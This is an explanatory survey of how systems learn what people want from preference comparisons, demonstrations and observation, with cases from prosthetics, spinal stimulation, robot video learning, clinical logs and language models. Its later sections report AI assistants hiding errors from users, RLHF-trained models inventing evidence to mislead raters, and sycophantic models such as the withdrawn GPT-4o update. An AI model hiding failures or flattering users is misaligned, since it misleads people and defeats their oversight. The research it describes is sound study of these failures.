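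However, beating random settings is a lenient test. Someone who never made mistakes could try 21 random settings, keep the favourite after each of 20 comparisons, and end up with one that beats a new random setting 95% of the time. Mistakes would lower this figure, but a score of 91% doesn't show that carefully chosen questions did better than random ones. Simulations by Taddei and colleagues provide better evidence. With error-free answers, their methods found better settings than random questions did, and the advantage was larger with four settings than with two.

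The second amputee's results show that preferences can be inconsistent when differences are hard to feel. This person preferred a random setting to the tuned one in three of nine checks, and in two of those three the knee bent to almost the same angle with both settings. The three runs also gave different best moments for the knee to start bending, at 43%, 53% and 60% of the step cycle, which span most of the permitted range of 40% to 60%. Several settings may have felt equally good, in which case the differences between runs are harmless, or the person may have been tired. Taddei and colleagues found that users had trouble telling settings apart late in a run, when the software was testing a small region, and suggest requiring a minimum difference between candidates.

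Liu and colleagues also report that the tuned exoskeleton reduced energy use by about 15% compared with walking without assistance. Only two or three people took part in these tests. The researchers didn't compare the tuned settings with standard ones, so the tuning may account for little of the saving.

Sixteen of the 18 people in the table were able-bodied, but the devices are mainly for people who aren't. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Someone with little feeling in their legs may also be unable to perceive some of the differences the able-bodied volunteers noticed.

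### Spinal-cord stimulation

Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord can restore some voluntary movement after paralysis, but nobody can demonstrate the right pulse of current. In *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) studied five people who had lost voluntary leg movement through injury and had implanted stimulators.

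The 16 electrodes alone allow trillions of settings, so the researchers had the software use comparisons to tune only the frequency and width of the pulses. Clinicians first chose the electrodes by watching for movement and measuring muscle activity, and participants then chose the arrangement they liked best from these. Participants also adjusted the current's strength themselves. *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, a paper from the same trial, reports currents of 2.9 to 16 milliamps.

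Each month, clinicians loaded up to 15 settings into the stimulator. Participants used one movement setting a day at home without knowing its values. In the evening they compared it with the previous day's setting, and they could also compare it with others from the same month. Each person gave at least 220 answers over the trial. In a typical month, six of the nine movement settings were new and three had done well before, so that nobody had to spend the whole month on untried settings.

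To test what the software had learned, Zhao and colleagues asked participants to compare settings during a 30-second leg exercise. The software correctly predicted 62 of 96 choices (65%), significantly better than guessing, but for one participant it was right less than half the time. Some of the errors may have occurred because the earlier daily answers were based on a whole day of use rather than half a minute. The software did better when both settings were among the person's four favourites, probably because it had more data on those settings.

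Leg movement was stronger at higher predicted preference, but only up to a point, and then it levelled off. Participants may also have cared about comfort, muscle spasms and fine control, which the movement score didn't measure well. Several quality-of-life scores improved during the trial, but everyone received tuned stimulation, so the improvement could have come from the stimulation itself or from practice.

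Preferences can also change during such a long search. Zhao and colleagues suggest that patients may first want large movements and later want precise ones. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a 2025 review, also warns that patients' needs change over time. Giving old and new answers equal weight, as the trial did, could therefore produce a setting that suited the patient a year ago but no longer does.

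Direct measurement is faster when it captures the goal. In a clinical experiment in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), software looked for stimulation that activated one muscle more than the others. Each trial lasted 800 milliseconds, and sensors recorded the muscles' response, so the software could recommend 441 trials for one patient. Collecting 441 answers at one comparison a day would take over a year. However, sensors that detect which muscle contracted can't measure whether the patient likes the result. The search also needed limits, so the researchers allowed only electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience.

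### Judging and producing in language models

Developers of language models also ask people to judge answers that those people might not have been able to write. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

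This is a reason to ask people for judgments, but it doesn't explain how best to use them. Developers usually train a reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning. They could instead train the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely, which is closer to copying. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the success of the two-step method is puzzling. A reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, and the answers the language model generates during training contain no new information about what people want.

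Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations and found the most support for a gap between generation and verification. When good answers are hard to produce but can be judged by a fairly simple standard, a reward model can learn that standard from the data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best under some simple standard, instead of every policy the network could represent.

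For the robot arm, identifying the reward function takes far less information than identifying a trajectory. If each of the four reward weights has ten possible values, there are 10,000 reward functions, and identifying one takes about 13.3 bits. A trajectory with 21 waypoints for an arm with seven joints consists of 147 numbers, and if each has ten possible values, identifying one trajectory takes about 488 bits. A learner that knows the reward function can compute the trajectory without asking the person anything more, while a learner that copies has to get much more of the trajectory from the data.

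If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should lose its advantage when the standard is as complicated as the behaviour. Suppose a company spells 1,000 product names arbitrarily. A reward model has to learn all 1,000 spellings to recognise the correct ones, and a language model has to learn the same spellings to write them, so it would be simpler to train the language model to copy the list.

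For people, too, judging an answer is sometimes no easier than producing one. A person without a calculator has to do the multiplication to check an answer to "What is 89 × 97?" Factual questions with one-word answers are similar, since someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't reliably tell whether "Sydney" or "Canberra" is correct. In such cases, a person who can judge can usually also demonstrate, and a written answer gives the learner more information than a choice between two answers.

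Judging a task can be easier than demonstrating it for people without being easier for the learner. Most people know at once whether a joke is funny, even if they could never have written it. But learning what makes jokes funny may be as hard for a network as learning to write them. In that case, it would still make sense to ask people for preferences, but reinforcement learning on a reward model might not beat simpler training on the same preferences.

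### When people can neither perform nor judge

Preference queries are useful because recognising a good result takes less skill than producing one. They lose this advantage when the person can do neither, for example when a language model writes two proofs of a difficult theorem and the person comparing them can't follow either.

Random guesses are worthless but fairly harmless. However, people seldom choose completely at random. They may prefer the proof that sounds more confident, and evaluators do get misled in such ways. If they pick the confident proof 80% of the time, regardless of whether it is correct, the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 gives a reward of 1.4 points for confidence and zero for correctness.

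Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because a policy trained to maximise this reward will learn to produce whatever sounds most confident. Copying human proofs, even poor ones, would at least keep the policy close to what people write. A proof checker, which tests each step by fixed rules, would be a better source of reward because it doesn't depend on the person's understanding.

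People can often judge part of the result. Someone wearing an exoskeleton can feel whether a gait is comfortable but not whether it will damage their hips over ten years. The designer can still ask which gait is more comfortable, but has to use measurements and medical knowledge to set limits on hip load, and apply those limits before showing the wearer any options.

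## When can a system infer what people want by watching them, and when does this fail?

Observations come from what people do anyway, whereas demonstrations and preference queries require someone to stop and teach the system. A head-mounted camera records hours of a cook's hand movements, a hospital's computers log every prescription, and a tidy kitchen shows how its owner likes things.

The main advantage of everyday video is its quantity. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HumanScale* that about 20,000 hours of robot data are publicly available, while HumanNet, the video collection they drew on, holds a million hours of human activity. Even a cheap remote-control station for collecting robot data costs about $20,000 and needs a trained operator for every hour of data. Everyday video needs neither, although developers still have to filter it, review it for privacy and estimate where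 people's hands were.

Each kind of record leaves something out. Video shows what people's hands did but not the commands that would make a robot do the same. A log of routine decisions contains the actions but not the reasons for them. The state in which people leave their surroundings shows only the result of their actions.

### What an intact vase reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an intact vase that stands in the way. Like the pristine carpet described earlier, the vase suggests that the residents have been avoiding it.

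Suppose the vase stands on the shortest path through a hallway. Someone who doesn't care about it knocks it over on half of all days, and someone who does care knocks it over on 5% of days. The chance that the vase is still intact after five days is 3% in the first case and 77% in the second. If a robot initially considers both cases equally likely and finds the vase intact after five days, it should be 96% sure that the person cares. If the vase arrived only yesterday, the robot should be 66% sure. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether the person cares.

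The inference therefore depends on a history the robot has to assume. It works best for things that would have changed if nobody had made an effort to prevent it. It can mislead because people don't choose everything about their surroundings. An owner who hates dust but works two jobs may have dusty shelves, and a robot that treats the dust as a choice will leave it there.

### Working out the missing actions

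With video, the learner at least sees the behaviour, but it can't clone actions that aren't in the record. One solution is to estimate them with an inverse dynamics model. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, use this method with a handheld gripper:

1. The robot follows random paths around its workspace, while software records its positions and the commands that produced them.
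2. A network learns to predict the command from consecutive positions.
3. A person performs the task with the handheld gripper, and the network estimates which commands would have moved the robot in the same way.
4. The policy learns to copy the estimated commands.

The first step doesn't require anyone to teach the robot, but the robot may have to run for a long time before the model is accurate. The estimates are also unreliable for movements unlike any the robot has made. And some actions have no visible effect. For example, someone who pushes a jammed drawer with a force of 5 newtons looks much the same as someone who pushes it with 50.

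Another approach matches the situations that the person visits instead of estimating the person's actions. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive situations in the person's record from pairs produced by the robot. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's policy, which earns a reward whenever the discriminator classifies the robot's pairs as the person's. If the discriminator eventually does no better than chance, the robot is visiting the same situations as the person in the same proportions, whatever commands it used.

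Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that methods of this general type, which don't model the robot's dynamics, have grown in recent years while inverse dynamics models have become less dominant. But most of those in their survey need the robot to practise during training, which involves failed attempts. Differences in appearance can also undermine training. If the person's video shows skin and the robot's shows metal, the discriminator can separate them perfectly without using the movement, and the policy gets no useful guidance. This problem is less likely when both records describe the situation in the same terms, such as the position of the cup.

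The third approach, latent action learning, can use ordinary video. It trains two networks together. The first takes two consecutive frames and compresses the change between them into a short list of numbers, called the latent action. The second predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and the latent action. If only a hand is moving, the most useful thing for the latent action to encode is the hand's movement. A policy can then learn to predict latent actions from a large collection of video, and a small decoder, trained on a few recordings with known actions, translates them into commands.

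But other things move too. In a video of a barista, customers walking past may change more of the picture than the barista's hands, so a latent action that describes the customers gives better predictions. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* why this is hard to avoid. The later frame's background is visible only in that frame, so the predicting network can learn about it only through the latent action. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the latent actions that predict best always contain some of this irrelevant information if the background varies enough.

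They also showed this with recordings of real robots. Each recording had a second version in which software had replaced the robot with a different one making the same movement. They extracted a latent action from the earlier frame of the original and the later frame of the altered version. This latent action should have contained only the movement, but when the second network combined it with the original earlier frame, the predicted picture resembled the replacement robot.

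*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much distractions hurt performance on four simulated bodies, using background videos, a shaking camera and changing colours. A standard latent action method did worse than cloning the few trajectories that had action labels. Changes to the networks doubled the method's performance, but this made it only slightly better than cloning.

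Using the same labels earlier helped most. Researchers usually learn latent actions from unlabelled video and use true actions only to train the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues used true actions while learning the latent actions. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, or 128 of 5,000 trajectories per task, this raised performance roughly fourfold, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled.

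Lee and colleagues analyse other remedies that work for a similar reason. Each pushes the latent action to stay the same when only the background changes. The learner can predict optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the image moves), compare the same movement under two different backgrounds or from two viewpoints, or start from an image network that is less sensitive to the background. *Segment to Focus* (2026) objects that using action labels brings back the dependence on them that latent actions were meant to remove, and looks for a remedy that needs no labels. For a designer who has access to the robot, though, labelling a hundred or so runs is often little work.

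### When the robot can't make the movement

Even if the learner knows exactly how the person moved, the robot may be unable to do the same because its joints turn less far, its arm has a lower top speed or its hand has two fingers instead of five. A policy that copies the movement anyway will fall behind or drift away from it.

Takahashi and colleagues check for this with a second network, a forward dynamics model, which predicts where a command will take the robot. The inverse model estimates the command for each piece of the person's movement, and the forward model predicts the result. If the robot would end up somewhere else, it can't follow the person. For each direction of movement or rotation, the score is

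feasibility = exp(−|predicted position − demonstrated position| / σ)

where σ sets the tolerance. Suppose the person moves the gripper 10 centimetres in one time step, but the robot could manage only 4. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the gap of 6 gives a score of 0.30, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

Takahashi and colleagues then used this score to give the demonstrators feedback. The gripper's handle vibrated when a movement was infeasible, and a screen afterwards showed the path with the infeasible parts marked in colour. Fifteen people inserted a peg while avoiding an obstacle, and traced circles on a table. Everyone began without feedback and then repeated both tasks with vibration, the display or both, with five people in each group. The researchers trained a separate policy on each person's data.

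| Feedback to the demonstrator | Robot's success at inserting the peg | Robot's success at tracing circles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Display | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Vibration helped more with the circles, where people's main mistake was moving too fast, which they could correct at once. The display helped more with the peg, which requires accurate positioning. With feedback, the learner also filtered out infeasible parts of the demonstrations, but this explains little of the improvement. When the learner had all the demonstrations given with both kinds of feedback, success was almost the same without this filter. With only half of them, the filter raised success with the peg from 32% to 76%. Practice may explain some of the improvement with feedback, because the session without feedback always came first.

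The feedback shows people which parts of a movement the robot can't follow, but they have to work out what to do instead. It also requires them to teach the robot deliberately rather than simply be observed, so it can't be used with existing video.

HAND, a method Bıyık describes, avoids the problem by using stored recordings of the robot's own movements. It tracks the path of a person's hand in a single video, finds pieces of those recordings with a similar path and surroundings, and trains the policy on them. The robot has already made these movements, so they are feasible. Learning a new task took less than four minutes in real trials. But the method depends on the robot having done something similar before.

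### What robots now learn from human video

The largest recent projects combine these ideas. The developers use software to estimate the positions of people's hands in first-person video, and treat the changes in position as actions. They pretrain a model on this data, then train it further on a smaller amount of robot data.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,854 hours of video and a robot hand with 22 joints. They tested five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The robot still needed 20 to 100 remote-control demonstrations for each task.

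A small amount of carefully matched data reduced that number. The researchers recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at similar tables with the same camera set-up. After also training on these recordings, the robot learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. It succeeded 55% of the time at unscrewing water bottles. Models failed if their training left out either the large video collection or the matched recordings.

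Human video can even be better than robot data for pretraining. Ma and colleagues compared pretraining on 5,000 hours of each, followed by training on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks missing from those demonstrations, errors in predicting the robot's actions kept falling as the researchers added more human video, but stopped falling early with robot data. This is probably because human video is more varied, while robot recordings tend to repeat a few scripted tasks in the same few places.

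Adding more video brings diminishing returns. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), the success rate on simulated tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of video, from 100 hours to 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours therefore added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000, but required ten times as much additional video.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much smaller benefits. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where the robot's wrist should go fell by 10% to 20%, but predictions of wrist rotation and finger positions didn't consistently improve. In a simulated kitchen, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% with another. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the gains are only 13 and 14 successes, and either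 could be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated hand positions obscure small finger movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. This seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' results with bottle caps and syringes. But Yuan and colleagues used only amounts of video near the bottom of the range that Zheng and colleagues tested, where models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours soon began to overfit. Fine finger control may need far more video than wrist movements do.

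Many studies that train a model on both human and robot data use staged recordings, in which people deliberately move much as the robot would. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, instead used 28 hours of people cooking naturally, filmed by several cameras at once so that software could locate their hands accurately. They tested six tasks on a real robot.

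| Training data and method | Average success |
|---|---|
| 150 robot demonstrations per task | 12% |
| The same, plus human video with accurate hand positions | 42% |
| The same, plus human video with hand positions estimated from one camera | 25% |
| The same, plus accurate human video, but with the same network parts handling human and robot actions | 18% |
| 500 robot demonstrations per task | 54% |
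| The same, plus human video with accurate hand positions | 66% |

Internet video usually comes from a single camera, so the 25% figure is more realistic for now. The fourth row shows that accurate tracking isn't enough, because people move differently from robots even when they do the same thing. Li and colleagues therefore gave each body separate parts of the network to take in and produce actions. Human video also helped less when robot data was plentiful.

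A system may not need hand positions at all. The model in *Ego Guidance* (2026) learns from unlabelled video by predicting what the camera will see next, and learns actions only from robots. This improved performance on robot tasks unlike those in training, and more video improved it further.

All of these systems learn how people move, which is enough if the designer has already decided that the robot should unscrew the cap. Inferring people's goals from recordings is a different problem, and more hours of recording may not solve it.

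### When the record omits the reason

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts. Half are severely ill in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but nobody records. The doctors treat those 500 and none of the others.

In the log, 1,000 identical patients came in and half received treatment. A noisily rational model with β = 1 has to explain this with a single difference in reward:

P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(treat) − R(don't treat)])) = 0.5

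The only solution is a difference of zero, so the learner infers that doctors don't care whether these patients get treatment, although every decision was firm. More data increases the learner's confidence in this mistake. With 10,000 patients, it would assign about 95% probability to the difference being within 0.04 of zero.

This mistake can greatly reduce the benefit to patients. Suppose treatment is worth 20 points to a severely ill patient and does 4 points of harm to anyone else. The doctors' choices then gain 10 points per patient on average, and treating everybody would gain 8. A system that infers that treatment makes no difference will treat nobody if treatment has even a slight drawback, and so will gain nothing.

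Adding outcomes to the log doesn't necessarily help. Suppose doctors treat only the severe illness, which kills 50% of patients without treatment and 30% with it, while the milder illness kills 5%. In the log, 30% of treated patients will have died, compared with 5% of untreated ones. A learner that takes these figures at face value will conclude that the treatment is dangerous, because it ignores severity, which statisticians call a confounder.

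The best remedy is to record what the doctor saw, and even a rough record is useful. If a nurse notes whether each patient looks severely ill and is right 80% of the time, the doctors will have treated 80% of the patients marked as severely ill and 20% of the rest. The model now infers a difference of +1.4 for the first group and −1.4 for the second. The sizes are still wrong, but the system would treat mostly the right people. If nobody knows what is missing, the designer can pick a few dozen pairs of patients with matching charts, only one of whom was treated, and ask the doctors why.

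In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing in intensive care units*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer rewards from real clinical records of when clinicians took patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they gave. The inferred weights suggested that clinicians cared more about a stable heart rate and breathing rate than about oxygen measurements.

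This may be right, but a reason missing from the record could produce the same pattern. For example, a clinician may keep a patient on a ventilator because the patient's cough is too weak to clear their airway. If the record leaves out the cough, the clinician will appear to be ignoring good oxygen readings. The researchers evaluated their result by how well the learned policy matched the clinicians' decisions, but a good match on the recorded variables can't rule out a missing reason.

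*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) models clinicians as weighing the predicted outcomes of each possible treatment, and corrects those predictions for recorded factors that influenced both treatment choice and outcome. This correction would prevent the error about the dangerous treatment if severity were in the chart. But it assumes the record contains every such factor, so it wouldn't work for the 1,000 patients above.

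### When people don't act on what they want

The doctors in the example made good decisions, but people often don't, and then the learner has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

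Take a beginner who loses every game of chess. Each row of this table predicts exactly the same moves:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Tries to win, but makes a beginner's mistakes |
| Nothing | Plays these particular moves regardless |
| To play these particular moves | Always does what they want most |
| To avoid these particular moves | Always does what they want least |
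| To lose | Does the reverse of what a beginner who wanted to lose would do |

Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains with a perfectly rational person, because watching the person in more situations may not reduce it. Without further assumptions, for every policy the system could follow, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward function.

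Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first row, even though it is the only one that sounds simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Every program that fits must be able to generate the person's moves. A few extra lines turn such a program into the second, third or fourth row, so those rows are always close to the shortest possible. The sensible explanation must also specify which moves are mistakes and how bad each one is. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of both the reward function and the planner.

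The paper proves that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any, provided that the programming language is reasonable. The claim that the sensible explanation is much more complicated is a conjecture, supported by the long list of known human biases and the disagreement between people about what is rational. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is enough to cause trouble.

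Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring what people want by watching them is hopeless. People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the practical question is which ones to build into a system.

Existing methods already make some such assumptions. The noisily rational model assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out the second, fourth and last rows, but a system using it may then infer that the beginner wants to lose. Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption of the same kind when they limit how far each demonstrator falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann point to work that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. A designer can also learn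 the planner in the same way as β, by giving people a known goal. If we ask the beginner to try to win, we can learn from their moves what kinds of mistakes they make.

Asking people what they want is simpler still. It requires assuming that people mostly answer honestly, which is much easier to defend than assuming that they mostly act in their own interest. The assumption is needed because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who wants to lose could still say "I want to win" if their planner were perverse enough.

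The difference between the two shows up in engagement logs, the records of what people click on, watch and reply to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a newest-first timeline. The algorithm showed them more posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side, and users reported that such posts made them feel worse about that side. They didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected, but a learner that treated every click as a noisily rational choice would infer that they did.

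Stated preferences can also mislead. People may be embarrassed to admit what they enjoy, and Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' answers reduced hostile content but might reinforce echo chambers. Still, a platform can use a small number of answers to interpret a large log of behavior. Suppose it asks 2,000 people whether the last video they finished was worth their time, and 80% say yes for cooking videos but only 35% for political arguments. The platform then has evidence, which more click data could not have provided, that finishing a cooking video is a better sign that the viewer valued it than finishing a political argument is.

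## When are preference queries the wrong choice?

People who have just watched a video know whether it was worth their time, so a platform can ask them. Preference queries often lack this advantage. Sometimes people have nothing useful to compare, and sometimes the learner misinterprets a clear answer.

### Too much to learn from scratch

A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so learning a complicated reward function takes many answers. Identifying four reward weights with ten possible values each takes 13.3 bits, or about 25 answers at 0.53 bits each. With 20 weights, it takes 66 bits, or about 125 answers. Both figures are minimums because they assume that every question reveals as much as the first. A network that must also learn which features of the image matter needs far more answers. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game.

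Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, prove an upper limit on the error in a learned model of a person's answers when the rewards are weighted sums of known features. The limit grows in proportion to the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Doubling the number of features therefore requires four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee, although a real learner may do better.

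The best fix is to reduce how much has to be learned from the answers. A designer can choose a few features in advance, or start with a policy that already performs the task and use preferences only to adjust it. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) takes the second approach with diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movement by refining random numbers in steps. The policies first learn from demonstrations, and people's preferences then steer them towards one way of doing the task. Normally each answer counts against every policy that disagrees with it, so a wrong answer can rule out the best policy. RoDiF rules out policies more cautiously, and it still performed well when 30% of the answers were wrong.

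### Nothing worth showing

Suppose an untrained robot gets a key into a lock in one clip out of 10,000. A person who makes 700 comparisons sees 1,400 clips and has a 13% chance of seeing even one success. The person can reward partial progress, as with the backflip, but if every clip shows the arm waving far from the lock, the answers are close to random.

A few demonstrations can solve this problem. If a policy cloned from them succeeds 20% of the time, 32% of random pairs of its attempts will contain one success and one failure. Each of those pairs gives the person an easy and useful choice.

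The behaviour to be compared can also be too expensive to produce. A steelworks that asks its engineers which of two furnace settings gives better steel has to make a batch with each. If a batch costs $10,000, a hundred comparisons between new batches cost $2 million. Comparing each new batch with the previous one cuts this to about $1 million. Simulations and old recordings are cheaper, but a simulation may be inaccurate, and recordings can't cover settings that nobody has tried.

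### When the person can't see what happened

Even when there is plenty to compare, the person may see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points to the user, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. Installation succeeds 60% of the time, and the log records every success. If the log contains nothing about the program, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The user therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−8), or −0.8 points.

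| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.8 |
| Installs and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any error | −0.2 | 2.7 |

A reward model trained on this user's comparisons will learn the values in the last column, and reinforcement learning will then teach the assistant to hide errors. Hiding errors earns a higher reward unless the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%, in which case an empty log looks worse than an error message. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own version of this example, and their simulated assistant changed its behavior exactly there.

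They also prove a general result for cases in which the same events always produce the same record. Suppose the policy that looks best to the person isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults:

- Deceptive inflation: it leads the person to overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would.
- Overjustification: it gives up some real value to keep the person from underestimating its results.

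Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour for planning, but instead spends the whole hour describing the work in detail, which keeps the adviser better informed at the expense of the project. An assistant can similarly fill the log with messages that the user would rather not read.

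Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. Skipping the reward model and training a policy directly on the comparisons does not help, because the comparisons are already biased towards what looks good.

If the designer knows what people believe when they see each log, the learner can take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had led to the wrong action. The corrected learner chose the right action in three, although the researchers attribute one to luck. In practice, the designer would have to estimate these beliefs, which differ from person to person.

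Sometimes even perfect knowledge of those beliefs isn't enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so comparing logs can't reveal whether the user minds the hiding. The remedy is to show people more. Since full checks take time, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many quicker judgments.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

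Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge whether an answer to a question was correct, and 10 minutes to judge a program. The 35 evaluators for the questions were experienced readers, and the 10 for the programs were students who knew the programming language.

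| Task | Reward during training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of people's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, but the trained models became more convincing. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed the few tests that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, answers improved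 and the wrong ones fooled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems with the training. The software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

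The re-examination repeated the experiment in the second row of the table with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the short passages restored, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the information deliberately, because real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes.

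The re-examination didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But it is weak evidence about well-built systems. It better illustrates the problem Lang and colleagues analyse, where the source of the reward lacks important information. A designer should therefore check that raters and reward models have enough information to recognise a correct answer, and use tests instead of their judgment where tests exist.

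### When people approve of what doesn't help them

A person can see everything and still prefer an answer that is bad for them. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

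The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Thumbs ratings apply to single answers and preference queries compare answers, but in both cases people may favor an answer because it agrees with them.

The tests before release also missed the flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the users' positive response. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in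 GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

Experiments confirm that people can like advice that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering assistant. Those who talked to the flattering assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality.

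More flattery doesn't always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. About 400 people then discussed policy with one of the four versions or had it comment on their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the one without special instructions.

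Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered an extra-flattering assistant less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. These results are compatible if approval rises with flattery up to about the amount ordinary assistants give, then levels off or falls. They also compared their ordinary assistant with 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

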